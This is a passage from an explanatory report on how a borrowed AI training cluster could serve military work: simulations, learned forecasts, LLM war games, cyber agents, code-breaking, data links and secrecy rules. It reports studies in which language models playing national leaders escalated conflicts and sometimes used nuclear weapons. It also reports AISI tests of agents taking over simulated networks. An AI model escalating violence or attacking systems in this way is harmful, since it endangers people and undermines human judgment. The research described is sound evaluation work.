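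Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, share Crossroads, a supercomputer that TOP500 lists with Intel CPUs and no accelerators. They installed it in 2023, when GPUs had led supercomputing for years, which suggests that much of their software still needed CPUs. About 2,000 H100s would match Crossroads on the HPCG benchmark, but the laboratories would benefit only if their software could run on them.

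To port a program to GPUs, programmers first measure where it spends its time. They move the data into the GPU's memory and keep it there, because copying it back and forth can take more time than the GPU saves. Then they rewrite the main loops so that the GPU can update tens of thousands of the simulation's cells at once, and change the communication code so that GPUs exchange data directly. Programs with many branches, in which neighbouring cells follow different rules, may need a new algorithm.

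Finally, engineers must show that the new version is correct. A GPU adds numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits, so they must compare its results with the old program's and with experiments to establish that the differences are harmless. The US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project, which prepared about two dozen scientific applications and their supporting software for GPU machines, took seven years and cost $1.8 billion. Converting one program is a much smaller job, and AI coding tools may now shorten the rewriting considerably, but they can't replace missing experimental data, such as wind-tunnel measurements.

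A government short of time could run the program on the cluster's host CPUs without rewriting it. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers, each with two 56-core processors, for a total of 1.4 million cores, twice as many as Crossroads. The same number of GPUs in GB200 racks comes with about 3.6 million cores, but these are Arm cores, so software compiled for Intel's chips would need recompiling. Programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth would run slower per core than on Crossroads, whose CPUs have high-bandwidth memory. Conventional campaign simulations are well suited to host CPUs because they consist mostly of rules and random draws, and analysts run them thousands of times. The GPUs would sit idle or continue with other work that leaves the hosts enough capacity.

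### Learned weather models and other substitutes

Some AI models replace a simulation instead of speeding it up. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on about four decades of past weather data. The model takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses its output as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which took under a minute on one TPU. GraphCast beat ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

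Its successor GenCast produces many possible forecasts, so users can see how likely each outcome is. One 15-day forecast takes eight minutes on one TPU, so a thousand would take about 133 TPU-hours. In 2025, ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own learned model alongside those from its physics-based one.

Physics-based models are still necessary because they help turn scattered observations into the complete starting state that a learned model needs, and they helped produce the historical record it was trained on. Learned models are also weaker on events without precedent. Zhang and colleagues found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. A fleet can rely on a learned forecast in ordinary weather, but it should check a forecast of an unusual storm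 against a physics-based one.

Engineers train similar models to predict the pressure on an aircraft or the strength of a radar echo from its shape. These models produce predictions in seconds and use the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do best. But training them requires results from hundreds or thousands of conventional simulations, so they only help a military that has already run those simulations. A radically new missile may also be unlike anything in the training data.

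Published speed-ups also deserve suspicion. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed an AI model beat standard methods on equations related to fluid flow. Sixty of them compared the model with a weak conventional method, for example one that was slower than the best available or ran at needlessly high accuracy.

### War games played by language models

Language models can also play the human roles in a war game, which makes running the game ordinary inference. If one game takes 50,000 generated tokens, a million games would occupy about 540 GPUs for a day at DeepSeek's average rate. No staff could run even 1,000 games with human players.

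Language models that play leaders in a simulation may not behave like real ones. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models each play eight fictional nations in three scenarios, one of which began without conflict. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases chose to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games.

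No human group played the same games, so these results don't show how much the models' choices differ from people's. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on individual actions. Telling the models that their players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to their choices, although it should have made a large difference.

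More computing doesn't correct such a bias. A million games give a precise estimate of what the model would do, and a general who treats that estimate as a forecast of the enemy may be worse off than one who played ten games with people. It is more defensible to use the model to search for moves that planners have overlooked, because they can judge each move on its merits, regardless of how the model found it.

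## Cyber operations and code-breaking

Some cyber work suits a training cluster well, and some would barely use its accelerators.

| Work | Hardware it needs | What a large cluster adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that search software for flaws | Accelerators for the model, CPUs to run and test programs | Many searches at once |
| Conventional automated testing (fuzzing) | CPUs | Only its host processors |
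| Password guessing | GPUs, but not their matrix units | A few more characters |
| Trying every key of a sound cipher | More than anyone can build | Nothing useful |
| Looking for new weaknesses in a cipher | The same as for agents | Many attempts at once |

### Agents and their test environments

A language-model agent looks for software flaws by repeating a series of steps. The model reads part of a program and decides what to try. A CPU then carries that out, for example by running the program on an unusual input, and the model reads the result. The program runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a crash does no harm.

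The accelerators are therefore busy only part of the time. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on 144 ordinary software engineering tasks. The language model took 40–45% of the time, and starting the sandbox and running programs in it took the rest. On average an agent used only 8–13% of one CPU core, but its memory use could jump from about 185 megabytes to as much as 4 gigabytes for a second or two.

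Other measurements are much lower. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found peaks of 9 to 156 megabytes for coding tasks, and *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) found about 200 megabytes for a light, general-purpose sandbox. These studies didn't measure security work, which may require an agent to run a whole operating system or a small network of virtual machines.

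Nvidia's marketing suggests a rule of thumb of one CPU core per environment. Nvidia rates a rack of 256 Vera CPUs at more than 22,500 environments, or about 88 per CPU, and each Vera has 88 cores, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*.

A GB200 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 older CPUs with 72 cores each, enough for 2,592 environments at one per core. The GPUs could serve a similar number of agents. DeepSeek's chips each generated about 1,080 tokens a second on average. If the model generates 50 tokens a second when working for an agent, and does so 40–45% of the time, one chip can serve about 50 agents. The table compares the limits for 72 GPUs.

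| Hardware | Limit from cores (one per agent) | Limit from memory (4 GB per agent) | Limit from GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One GB200 rack | 2,592 | 4,300 | 3,600 |
| Nine H100 servers | 1,008 | 4,500 | 3,600 |

The GPU limit is the least certain, because a GB200 is faster than DeepSeek's chips but a frontier model probably needs more computing. A GB200 rack still looks fairly well balanced for this work, while H100 servers would run out of CPU cores with about 70% of their GPU capacity unused. Agents that use as little CPU time as those Zheng and colleagues measured could share cores, which would remove the shortage. It would be much worse with agents that test programs heavily. If each one kept eight cores busy, a GB200 rack could support only 324 of them, about 9% of what its GPUs could serve.

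Fuzzing would leave a training cluster's accelerators almost idle. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Each run is short and full of branches, so it suits a CPU. The 1.4 million host cores at a site with 100,000 H100s would make a very large fuzzing system, but the returns from adding machines diminish quickly. Böhme and Falk (2020) fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs and found that doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but that each additional flaw found within a fixed time requires exponentially more machines.

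An operator can get around the CPU limit by running the sandboxes on other machines. The model and the sandbox exchange mostly text, and the extra delay hardly matters. One Vera rack could hold the sandboxes for about six GB200 racks, and ordinary cloud servers would also work.

### The CPU shortage of 2026

Extra CPUs were hard to buy in 2026, partly because of demand from AI agents. In April, Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that demand was exceeding supply, especially for server CPUs, and that customers were buying more CPUs per accelerator. According to Intel figures in Tom's Hardware's *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying*, the ratio had moved from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and could reach one to one for agents. Server CPU prices had risen by as much as 20% since March. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026)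 reports that by July the shortage had pushed Chinese cloud companies into long-term purchase commitments.

Intel and AMD both profit from the belief that AI needs more CPUs, and AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* argues that customers need whole new racks of them. The price rises and purchase commitments are better evidence than either company's forecasts. But agents weren't the only cause of the shortage. CRN's *How Intel Got Caught Off Guard By A CPU Shortage Again* traces much of Intel's shortfall in late 2025 to chips from its older production lines. A government that borrowed a cluster in a hurry would probably do better to rent CPUs already running in a cloud than to order new ones.

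### How results grow with tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much a larger token budget improves agents' performance. Its tests include small hacking puzzles and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that an agent must take over step by step.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget per attempt raised the success rate on the puzzles by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10.

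Agents can also finish longer tasks when they are given more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

One of AISI's cyber ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack. With 100 million tokens per attempt, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, and its results were still improving at that limit. The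 Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version also completed AISI's second range, which simulates an industrial control system.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains level off. AISI's paper on the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau for models from every period it examined, although the largest useful token budget grew over time. Both can be right if the plateau for recent models on cyber tasks lies above 100 million tokens. An agent attacking software can also check its work by running it, and AISI found that extra tokens help most where such checks are possible.

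Even an attempt that uses 100 million tokens is a small load for a cluster. At DeepSeek's rate without stored input, it takes about 10 GPU-hours, or 300 with the same generous factor of 30 as in the Iran estimate. Colossus 1 could therefore make between 17,500 and about 530,000 such attempts a day. Few targets would justify so many. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. A whole cluster is useful only to someone with thousands of targets, or with a few problems hard enough to need trillions of tokens each.

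### What runs out before the machines

In practice, access to the target may limit an attacker well before computing power does. AISI gave Mythos Preview a connection to the simulated network, which had no active defenders, and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A military attacker has to find its own way in. It also needs to know what software the target runs, and ideally to have a copy, because agents can't test attacks on a system, such as an air-defense computer, that nobody has been able to reproduce.

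Defenders have an advantage because they already hold the source code and run the systems. The programmer Drew Breunig argues that to keep a system secure, defenders must use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them (cited in Willison, 2026). If so, a government might get more from a borrowed cluster by checking its own software than by attacking an enemy's.

The largest defensive effort so far supports this only in part. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The review could not separate the effect of a better model from that of a surge in spending. It reaches a firmer conclusion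 about exploits, the programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, it estimates that Mythos Preview is around seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building them (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

Such an effort also needs little computing compared with what a large cluster provides. At $2 per GPU-hour, the full $100 million value of Anthropic's credits would rent 50 million GPU-hours, or less than ten days of Colossus 1. Spending more doesn't always turn up more flaws, either. In curl, a data-transfer library that other tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

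People then have to confirm each flaw, judge how serious it is and repair it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results may depend mainly on how well people direct and check the models. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers' time. A cluster that produced 100 times as many reports would just create a backlog unless the agents also did most of the checking.

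A better model may help more than extra machines. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A government with the newest model and a few thousand GPUs could well be in a stronger position than one with an older model and a whole cluster.

### Passwords and keys

Well-designed systems store a password only as a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. To find the password, a program hashes guesses until a result matches the stored hash. The guesses are independent and many kinds of hash need little memory, so the work suits a GPU's ordinary circuits, though not its matrix units.

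If one GPU can make 100 billion guesses a second against an old, fast type of hash, 100,000 GPUs could try every eight-character password made from the 95 characters on an American keyboard in under a second. Trying every 12-character password would take 20 months, and every 16-character password 140 million years. Modern password hashes are deliberately slow. If they limit each GPU to 10,000 guesses a second, even the eight-character search takes the cluster 77 days. In a given time, the whole cluster can search random passwords only about two and a half characters longer than a single GPU can. People often choose predictable passwords, but a good list of guesses and a few servers may be enough to find those.

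Encryption keys are random and much longer. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Assume a cluster of one million accelerators, each testing a trillion keys a second, which is far more than a present-day GPU could manage. Together they test 10¹⁸ keys a second. On average the right key turns up halfway through the search:

(3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 2) ÷ 10¹⁸ = 1.7 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 5.4 trillion years.

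That is nearly 400 times the age of the universe. To read well-encrypted messages, an intelligence agency has to steal the key, exploit a mistake in the software, or find a weakness in the mathematics that makes most of the search unnecessary.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

AI models began to find cryptographic weaknesses in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main results by Mythos Preview, neither of which affects any system in use. The first concerns HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The model found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited. Exploiting it cut the work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A government could hardly get the same gain by adding hardware.

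The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and it remains impractical even against seven rounds because the attacker would need the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

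Each result cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. That would rent 50,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, so Colossus 1 could support about 100 such projects a day. Checking the results would be much harder. The AES attack took the model a week, but two researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If 100 projects a day each produced a result that was equally hard to check, keeping up would take about 6,000 researchers.

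Not every result needs so much checking. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can verify an end-to-end attack by seeing whether it recovers the key. For subtler speed-ups, a computer can check a formal proof, but an expert often still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

An efficient enough attack may not need a cluster to run once somebody has found it. Mythos Preview also broke a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices that normally has 24 rounds, with an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

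On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government of discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems currently in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expect attacks to improve.

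Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics, so correcting a programming error won't remove them. They don't affect the American post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027. The statement says there is no immediate threat to the public. That may well be true, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government were also trying to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

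The companies didn't name the algorithms. The weaknesses are probably in the public-key methods that computers use to agree on a secret key or prove their identity, since post-quantum standards replace those methods and not ciphers such as AES. The companies also didn't disclose their methods, the exact timing of the discoveries or the amount of computing involved. The unreleased models' work may have cost far more or far less than the $100,000 spent on each of the July results.

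It is also unknown whether carrying out the attacks would require a cluster. At the assumed speed of a trillion steps a second, one accelerator could finish an attack of 2⁶⁰ steps in two weeks. A million accelerators would need the same two weeks for 2⁸⁰ steps and about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰. A large cluster would therefore make a decisive difference only for attacks of roughly 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁵ steps, and only if the steps can run independently. Outside that range, the cluster would be useful mainly for finding a better attack.

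## Getting data to the cluster and answers back

The Persian Gulf is about 12,000 kilometres from the training clusters in Memphis and Abilene. That distance hardly matters for language-model work, but it rules out steering anything that moves fast. Slow radio links near the battlefield can also delay work that needs large amounts of imagery.

### From a drone to Memphis and back

Suppose a drone over the Gulf photographs a convoy, and an officer in the region asks a model running in Memphis whether the same trucks appear in last week's reports. The drone sends the picture by radio to a ground station, directly or through a satellite, and overland and undersea fibre carries it to the data center. The answer returns by fibre, then over a second radio or satellite link if the officer is in the field.

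Each stage adds delay and has limited bandwidth, measured here in bits per second. Distance accounts for most of the delay. Radio signals travel at 300,000 kilometres a second, and light in glass fibre at about 200,000. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up, so the trip up and down takes at least 0.24 seconds. Starlink's low-orbit satellites are only about 550 kilometres up. The fibre route from the Gulf to Memphis might be 18,000 kilometres, because cables don't follow a straight line. The table gives typical values.

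| Stage | One-way delay (seconds) | Bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct radio to a ground station 200 km away | under 0.001 | 10–274 megabits a second |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.25 | a few to tens of megabits a second per user |
| Low-orbit satellite | 0.01–0.03 | 10–40 megabits a second up, 100 or more down |
| Fibre from the Gulf to Memphis | 0.09 | 100 gigabits a second or more |
| Network inside the data center | under 0.001 | 400 gigabits a second per GPU |

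A round trip to the cluster takes about 0.68 seconds by geostationary satellite and fibre, or about 0.2 seconds if the satellite is in low orbit. From a headquarters already on fibre, it takes 0.18 seconds.

Imaging satellites add a much longer delay. Unless a satellite can relay its data through another one, it has to wait until it passes over a ground station, which can take an hour or more. A ten-minute pass at 1.2 gigabits a second delivers 90 gigabytes.

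### What the delay rules out

If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. The satellite and fibre links add 0.68 seconds. Moving the cluster from Memphis to the Gulf would save only the fibre's 0.18 seconds, less than 2% of the total, because an officer in the field would still need the satellite.

The delay can add up when an agent queries a distant database many times in a row. If the database is in the Gulf and the agent sends 200 queries, waiting for each answer before sending the next, travel time through the fibre alone adds 36 seconds. Keeping a copy of the database at the cluster removes that delay.

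The computer that steers a missile interceptor has to be on board, because the interceptor must correct its course many times a second in its last moments. An interceptor that destroys a ballistic missile by colliding with it may close on it at 4 kilometres a second, so the two come 720 metres closer during a 0.18-second round trip to a distant cluster, and 2.7 kilometres closer during one of 0.68 seconds. A language model would be too slow to steer the interceptor even on board, because it takes seconds to write an answer. A distant cluster could still help beforehand, for example by comparing thousands of possible positions for the launchers.

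Small attack drones are also hard to steer from far away. At 30 metres a second, a drone flies about 5 metres during the shorter round trip and 20 during the longer one, too far to dodge a tree. Large drones tolerate delay better because an onboard autopilot keeps them steady, and American crews in Nevada have flown Predators and Reapers over the Middle East by satellite for two decades. For much of that time, a second crew near the runway handled take-offs and landings, when the delay was most dangerous. A cluster in Memphis could likewise choose the area a drone should search next while the drone flies itself.

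### How long a petabyte takes

A 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to carry a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits). The table compares this with the text from the Pentagon's busiest day in the Iran war, which was 20 billion tokens, or about 80 gigabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

| Link | One petabyte | 80 gigabytes of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite terminal, 20 megabits a second | 12.7 years | 9 hours |
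| Military radio link, 274 megabits a second | 11 months | 39 minutes |
| Fibre, 10 gigabits a second | 9 days | 64 seconds |
| Fibre, 100 gigabits a second | 22 hours | 6 seconds |
| Fibre, 1 terabit a second | 2.2 hours | under a second |

A single satellite terminal could in principle have carried all the text for that day's language-model work. Video needs far more bandwidth: a compressed high-definition feed takes about 5 megabits a second, so 10,000 feeds would fill half of a 100-gigabit fibre link. The satellite link that carries data to the fibre is the tighter limit. An early US military Wideband Global Satcom satellite handles roughly 2 to 4 gigabits a second in total, enough for 400 to 800 feeds if it carried nothing else.

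Long links also run below their rated speed unless engineers tune them. A program sending a file usually pauses when too much data is still unconfirmed by the receiver. With a limit of 64 megabytes of unconfirmed data and a round trip of 0.18 seconds, one transfer uses less than 3% of a 100-gigabit link's capacity. Running many transfers at once solves this.

An agency could also fly the data over on disks. Thirty-four 30-terabyte drives hold a petabyte, but filling them takes about 33 hours even if all of them are written at once, and reading them at the other end takes just as long. Including the flight, the move takes nearly four days, which is faster than a 10-gigabit link but slower than a 100-gigabit one.

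### Why training sites are far from their users

Ordinary cloud data centers tend to be near their customers. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, writes that cloud engineers have chosen locations mainly for closeness to users, cost and legal requirements. A training run has no users waiting for it, so developers can choose sites for their electricity and land instead. SpaceXAI, for example, put Colossus 1 in a disused appliance factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines to supplement the grid.

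Power has since become even harder to find. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls it the most significant constraint on building data centers and estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May. It forecasts enough supply through 2030 in only one major data center area, Texas. In December 2025, PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes New Carlisle and New Albany, failed to secure enough committed power for 2027 and 2028, its first such shortfall.

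Training a model at a single site needs little outside bandwidth. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver in 80 minutes. Serving a chatbot also needs little, because the traffic is mostly text. Sites that train one model together, as Microsoft's do, need far more. Operators rarely publish the capacity of other sites' outside links, so a government that wanted to send in imagery would have to ask them. If there is unused fibre to the site, engineers can add capacity in weeks by installing optical equipment at each end. Laying a new cable can take a year or more.

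### Jamming, broken cables and processing at the edge

Iran attacked communications links early in the war. The Maritime Executive (2026) reports that strikes on the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain destroyed two large satellite terminals or the domes that protect them. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* says they were terminals that played a significant role in high-capacity military communications. It also reports that Iranian jamming disrupted Starlink connections in the region by up to 80% between late February and the end of April, but does not explain how the disruption was measured. The effect on American operations is unclear, since the military has other links.

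Undersea cables are easier to damage than to repair. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that all the cables through the Strait of Hormuz run close together in Omani waters. In March, only one of the regional repair company's five ships was inside the Gulf. A repair ship has to stay still while it works, which is dangerous in a war. Houthi attacks and permit restrictions delayed repairs to three Red Sea cables damaged in 2024, which took six months to fix.

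In May, after Iran announced fees on cables in the strait, the maritime data company Windward said that the cable installer Alcatel Submarine Networks had paused all repairs in the region. The National (2026) could not get a response from Alcatel. Windward's warning that the pause threatened the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia seems exaggerated. Mauldin notes that Europe–Asia cables come no closer than about 900 miles to the strait, and according to Scientific American, the Hormuz cables carry under 1% of international bandwidth. The Gulf states also have overland cables, but these may not be able to carry all the traffic if the undersea cables fail.

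A military can reduce its dependence on such links by processing data at the edge, on small computers near the sensors and troops, and sending only the results. If the link fails, an edge computer keeps working and stores its results until the link returns. The cluster searches the accumulated results and occasionally sends back a better model. A model with 8 billion weights, at one byte each, takes about 11 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second.

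The Pentagon sent such equipment forward during the Iran war. Stanley told Congress in May that his office was installing Maven-linked edge nodes with forward-deployed units, and that four more "tactical data nodes" would reach the region within days or weeks. He didn't say how many were already there, what chips they contained or whether they ran language models. He said they were meant to supply the command system with current tactical data, so some may mainly store and pass on information.

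An edge site can still do a lot of inference. The Pentagon wants containers of up to one megawatt, which could power about 500 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. At DeepSeek's rates, that is more than twice what the language models needed on the war's peak day, though well short of the 1,400 to 2,500 GPUs in the more cautious estimate. But an edge site could be captured, so a developer may be unwilling to put the weights of its best model in a truck near the front, and the troops there may have to use a weaker one.

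### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, an industry research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

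AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. According to Christian, standard disaster recovery plans failed because they assume that only one zone goes down. An enemy can choose to hit several zones in the same week.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Strikes Hit AWS Again as Tesla Moves to Cushion Gulf Disruption* reports a second disruption in Bahrain later in March. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone there failed in April and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two and promised its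 next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Many customers were back online much sooner than the data centers. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that Careem, a ride-hailing company, was fully operational two days after the first strikes. The news site EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand from its own computers. At that point Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said in September that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Recovery was harder for government agencies, banks and hospitals that were required by law to keep their data in the country, because they couldn't move it to a working region.

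Customers had already left Amazon's Bahrain site by July, so an attack there could disrupt little. Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the site, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) found no effect on Amazon's services.

A large AI service would be harder to move to another region than a ride-hailing app. Copying the weights is easy, but the new region also needs enough free accelerators, and the American Security Project says about 1% of data center capacity is still available. If a strike disabled 100,000 GPUs, their users would have to displace other customers elsewhere.

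Military use may also make a site more likely to be attacked. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck Amazon because the company supported the American military. According to the American Security Project, Iranian state media gave a different explanation, that the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted military and intelligence work. Neither statement establishes that they did. But under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, so a company that runs targeting software in a commercial cluster gives an enemy a stronger legal case for attacking the cluster.

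Memphis and Abilene are out of range of Iran's drones. Russia or China could reach them with long-range missiles, but only by attacking the American mainland and risking nuclear war. Sabotage is more likely. The American Security Project describes homemade explosives thrown at data centers' generators. It also describes a Chinese hacking campaign, Volt Typhoon, that gained lasting access to the American power and water systems data centers depend on. Damage to the electrical equipment could take longer to repair than damage to the chips. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* gives the waiting time for new transformers as more than two years in one passage and more than four in another.

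### One large site or many small ones

Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of destroying any given site during a war. A government that keeps all its chips at one site has a 10% chance of losing them all. If it spreads them over 20 sites, it should still expect to lose 10% of them, and it has an 88% chance of losing at least one site, but it has almost no chance of losing every chip.

This calculation assumes that sites fail independently, which the availability zones in the Gulf did not. Sites hundreds of kilometres apart, on different power grids, come closer to independence. Small sites may also be easier to attack, since each needs its own guards, backup power and staff, and an owner can afford better protection for one large site than for 20 small ones.

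Dispersal only helps with work that doesn't need all the chips on one fast network.

| Work | Can an operator split it across distant sites? |
| --- | --- |
| Language-model requests | Yes, with a copy of the model at each site |
| Image detection and transcription | Yes, if each site holds part of the archive |
| Agents searching for software flaws | Yes |
| Password guessing | Yes, with a different range of guesses at each site |
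| Many separate simulations | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Rollouts easily, weight updates less so |
| Pre-training | Only with very fast links between the sites and suitable software |
| One large simulation or network search | No, in most cases |

The case in the last row fails because of delay. A message between chips in one cluster takes a few microseconds, while a message between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 5,000. A simulation may have to wait that long at every step.

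The language models that militaries used in 2026 are easy to disperse because they need few chips. A government could reserve 1,000 GPUs at each of five sites in different parts of the country. If it lost two sites, it would still have 3,000 GPUs, more than the cautious estimate for the busiest day of the Iran war.

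## Secrecy rules and the ways proposed around them

Spreading chips over several sites helps a military only if each site may lawfully handle secret data, and commercial training clusters generally may not.

### What the rules require

American rules treat a data center that processes secrets much like a vault. They cover the building, the network, the staff and the software.

Computers that handle the most sensitive intelligence must be housed in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) that meets the standard set by Intelligence Community Directive 705. The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, the doors and walls need alarms, and guards must be able to respond within minutes. Any vent or duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) needs bars or a similar barrier. AI data centers have many openings for air, pipes and cables,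 so an ordinary hall would need a lot of building work. Rooms for data classified only as Secret follow similar but simpler rules.

Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet. Data leaving the building has to pass through NSA-approved encryption devices, the fastest of which handle on the order of 100 gigabits a second. A site that received large amounts of imagery would need several. Cloud companies also usually monitor and update their machines remotely, which isolation prevents, so they would have to install a separate copy of their tools inside the secure area.

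Anyone with unescorted access must be an American citizen with a security clearance. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Those systems held only unclassified data, but the practice had strayed far from the spirit of such rules, and Microsoft ended it within days of the report.

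The software needs an authorization to operate (ATO). To grant one, an official accepts the remaining risk in writing after assessors have checked the system against a long list of security controls. An authority to connect (ATC) then allows the system onto a military network.

For cloud services, the Pentagon combines these requirements into four impact levels. (Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.)

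| Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Public or low-risk | Ordinary commercial cloud | No citizenship rule |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | Software is enough | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data | Separate from non-government customers, by hardware or approved software | As for level 4 |
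| 6 | Secret | Dedicated machines on a closed network | US citizens with a clearance |

Top secret data falls outside the scale, and the intelligence agencies accredit those systems under their own rules. Within the scale, the requirements increase most between level 5 and level 6. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, runs at level 5, so a commercial cluster could take over similar work with a contract, a software review and some staffing changes, but Maven's classified work would need a different kind of building.

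### Converting a commercial site

If the owner of a training cluster wanted to qualify for Secret or top secret work, it would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Clear the company. The government checks who owns and controls it, and foreign investors can complicate this. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX already hold classified contracts, so for them this step is largely done.

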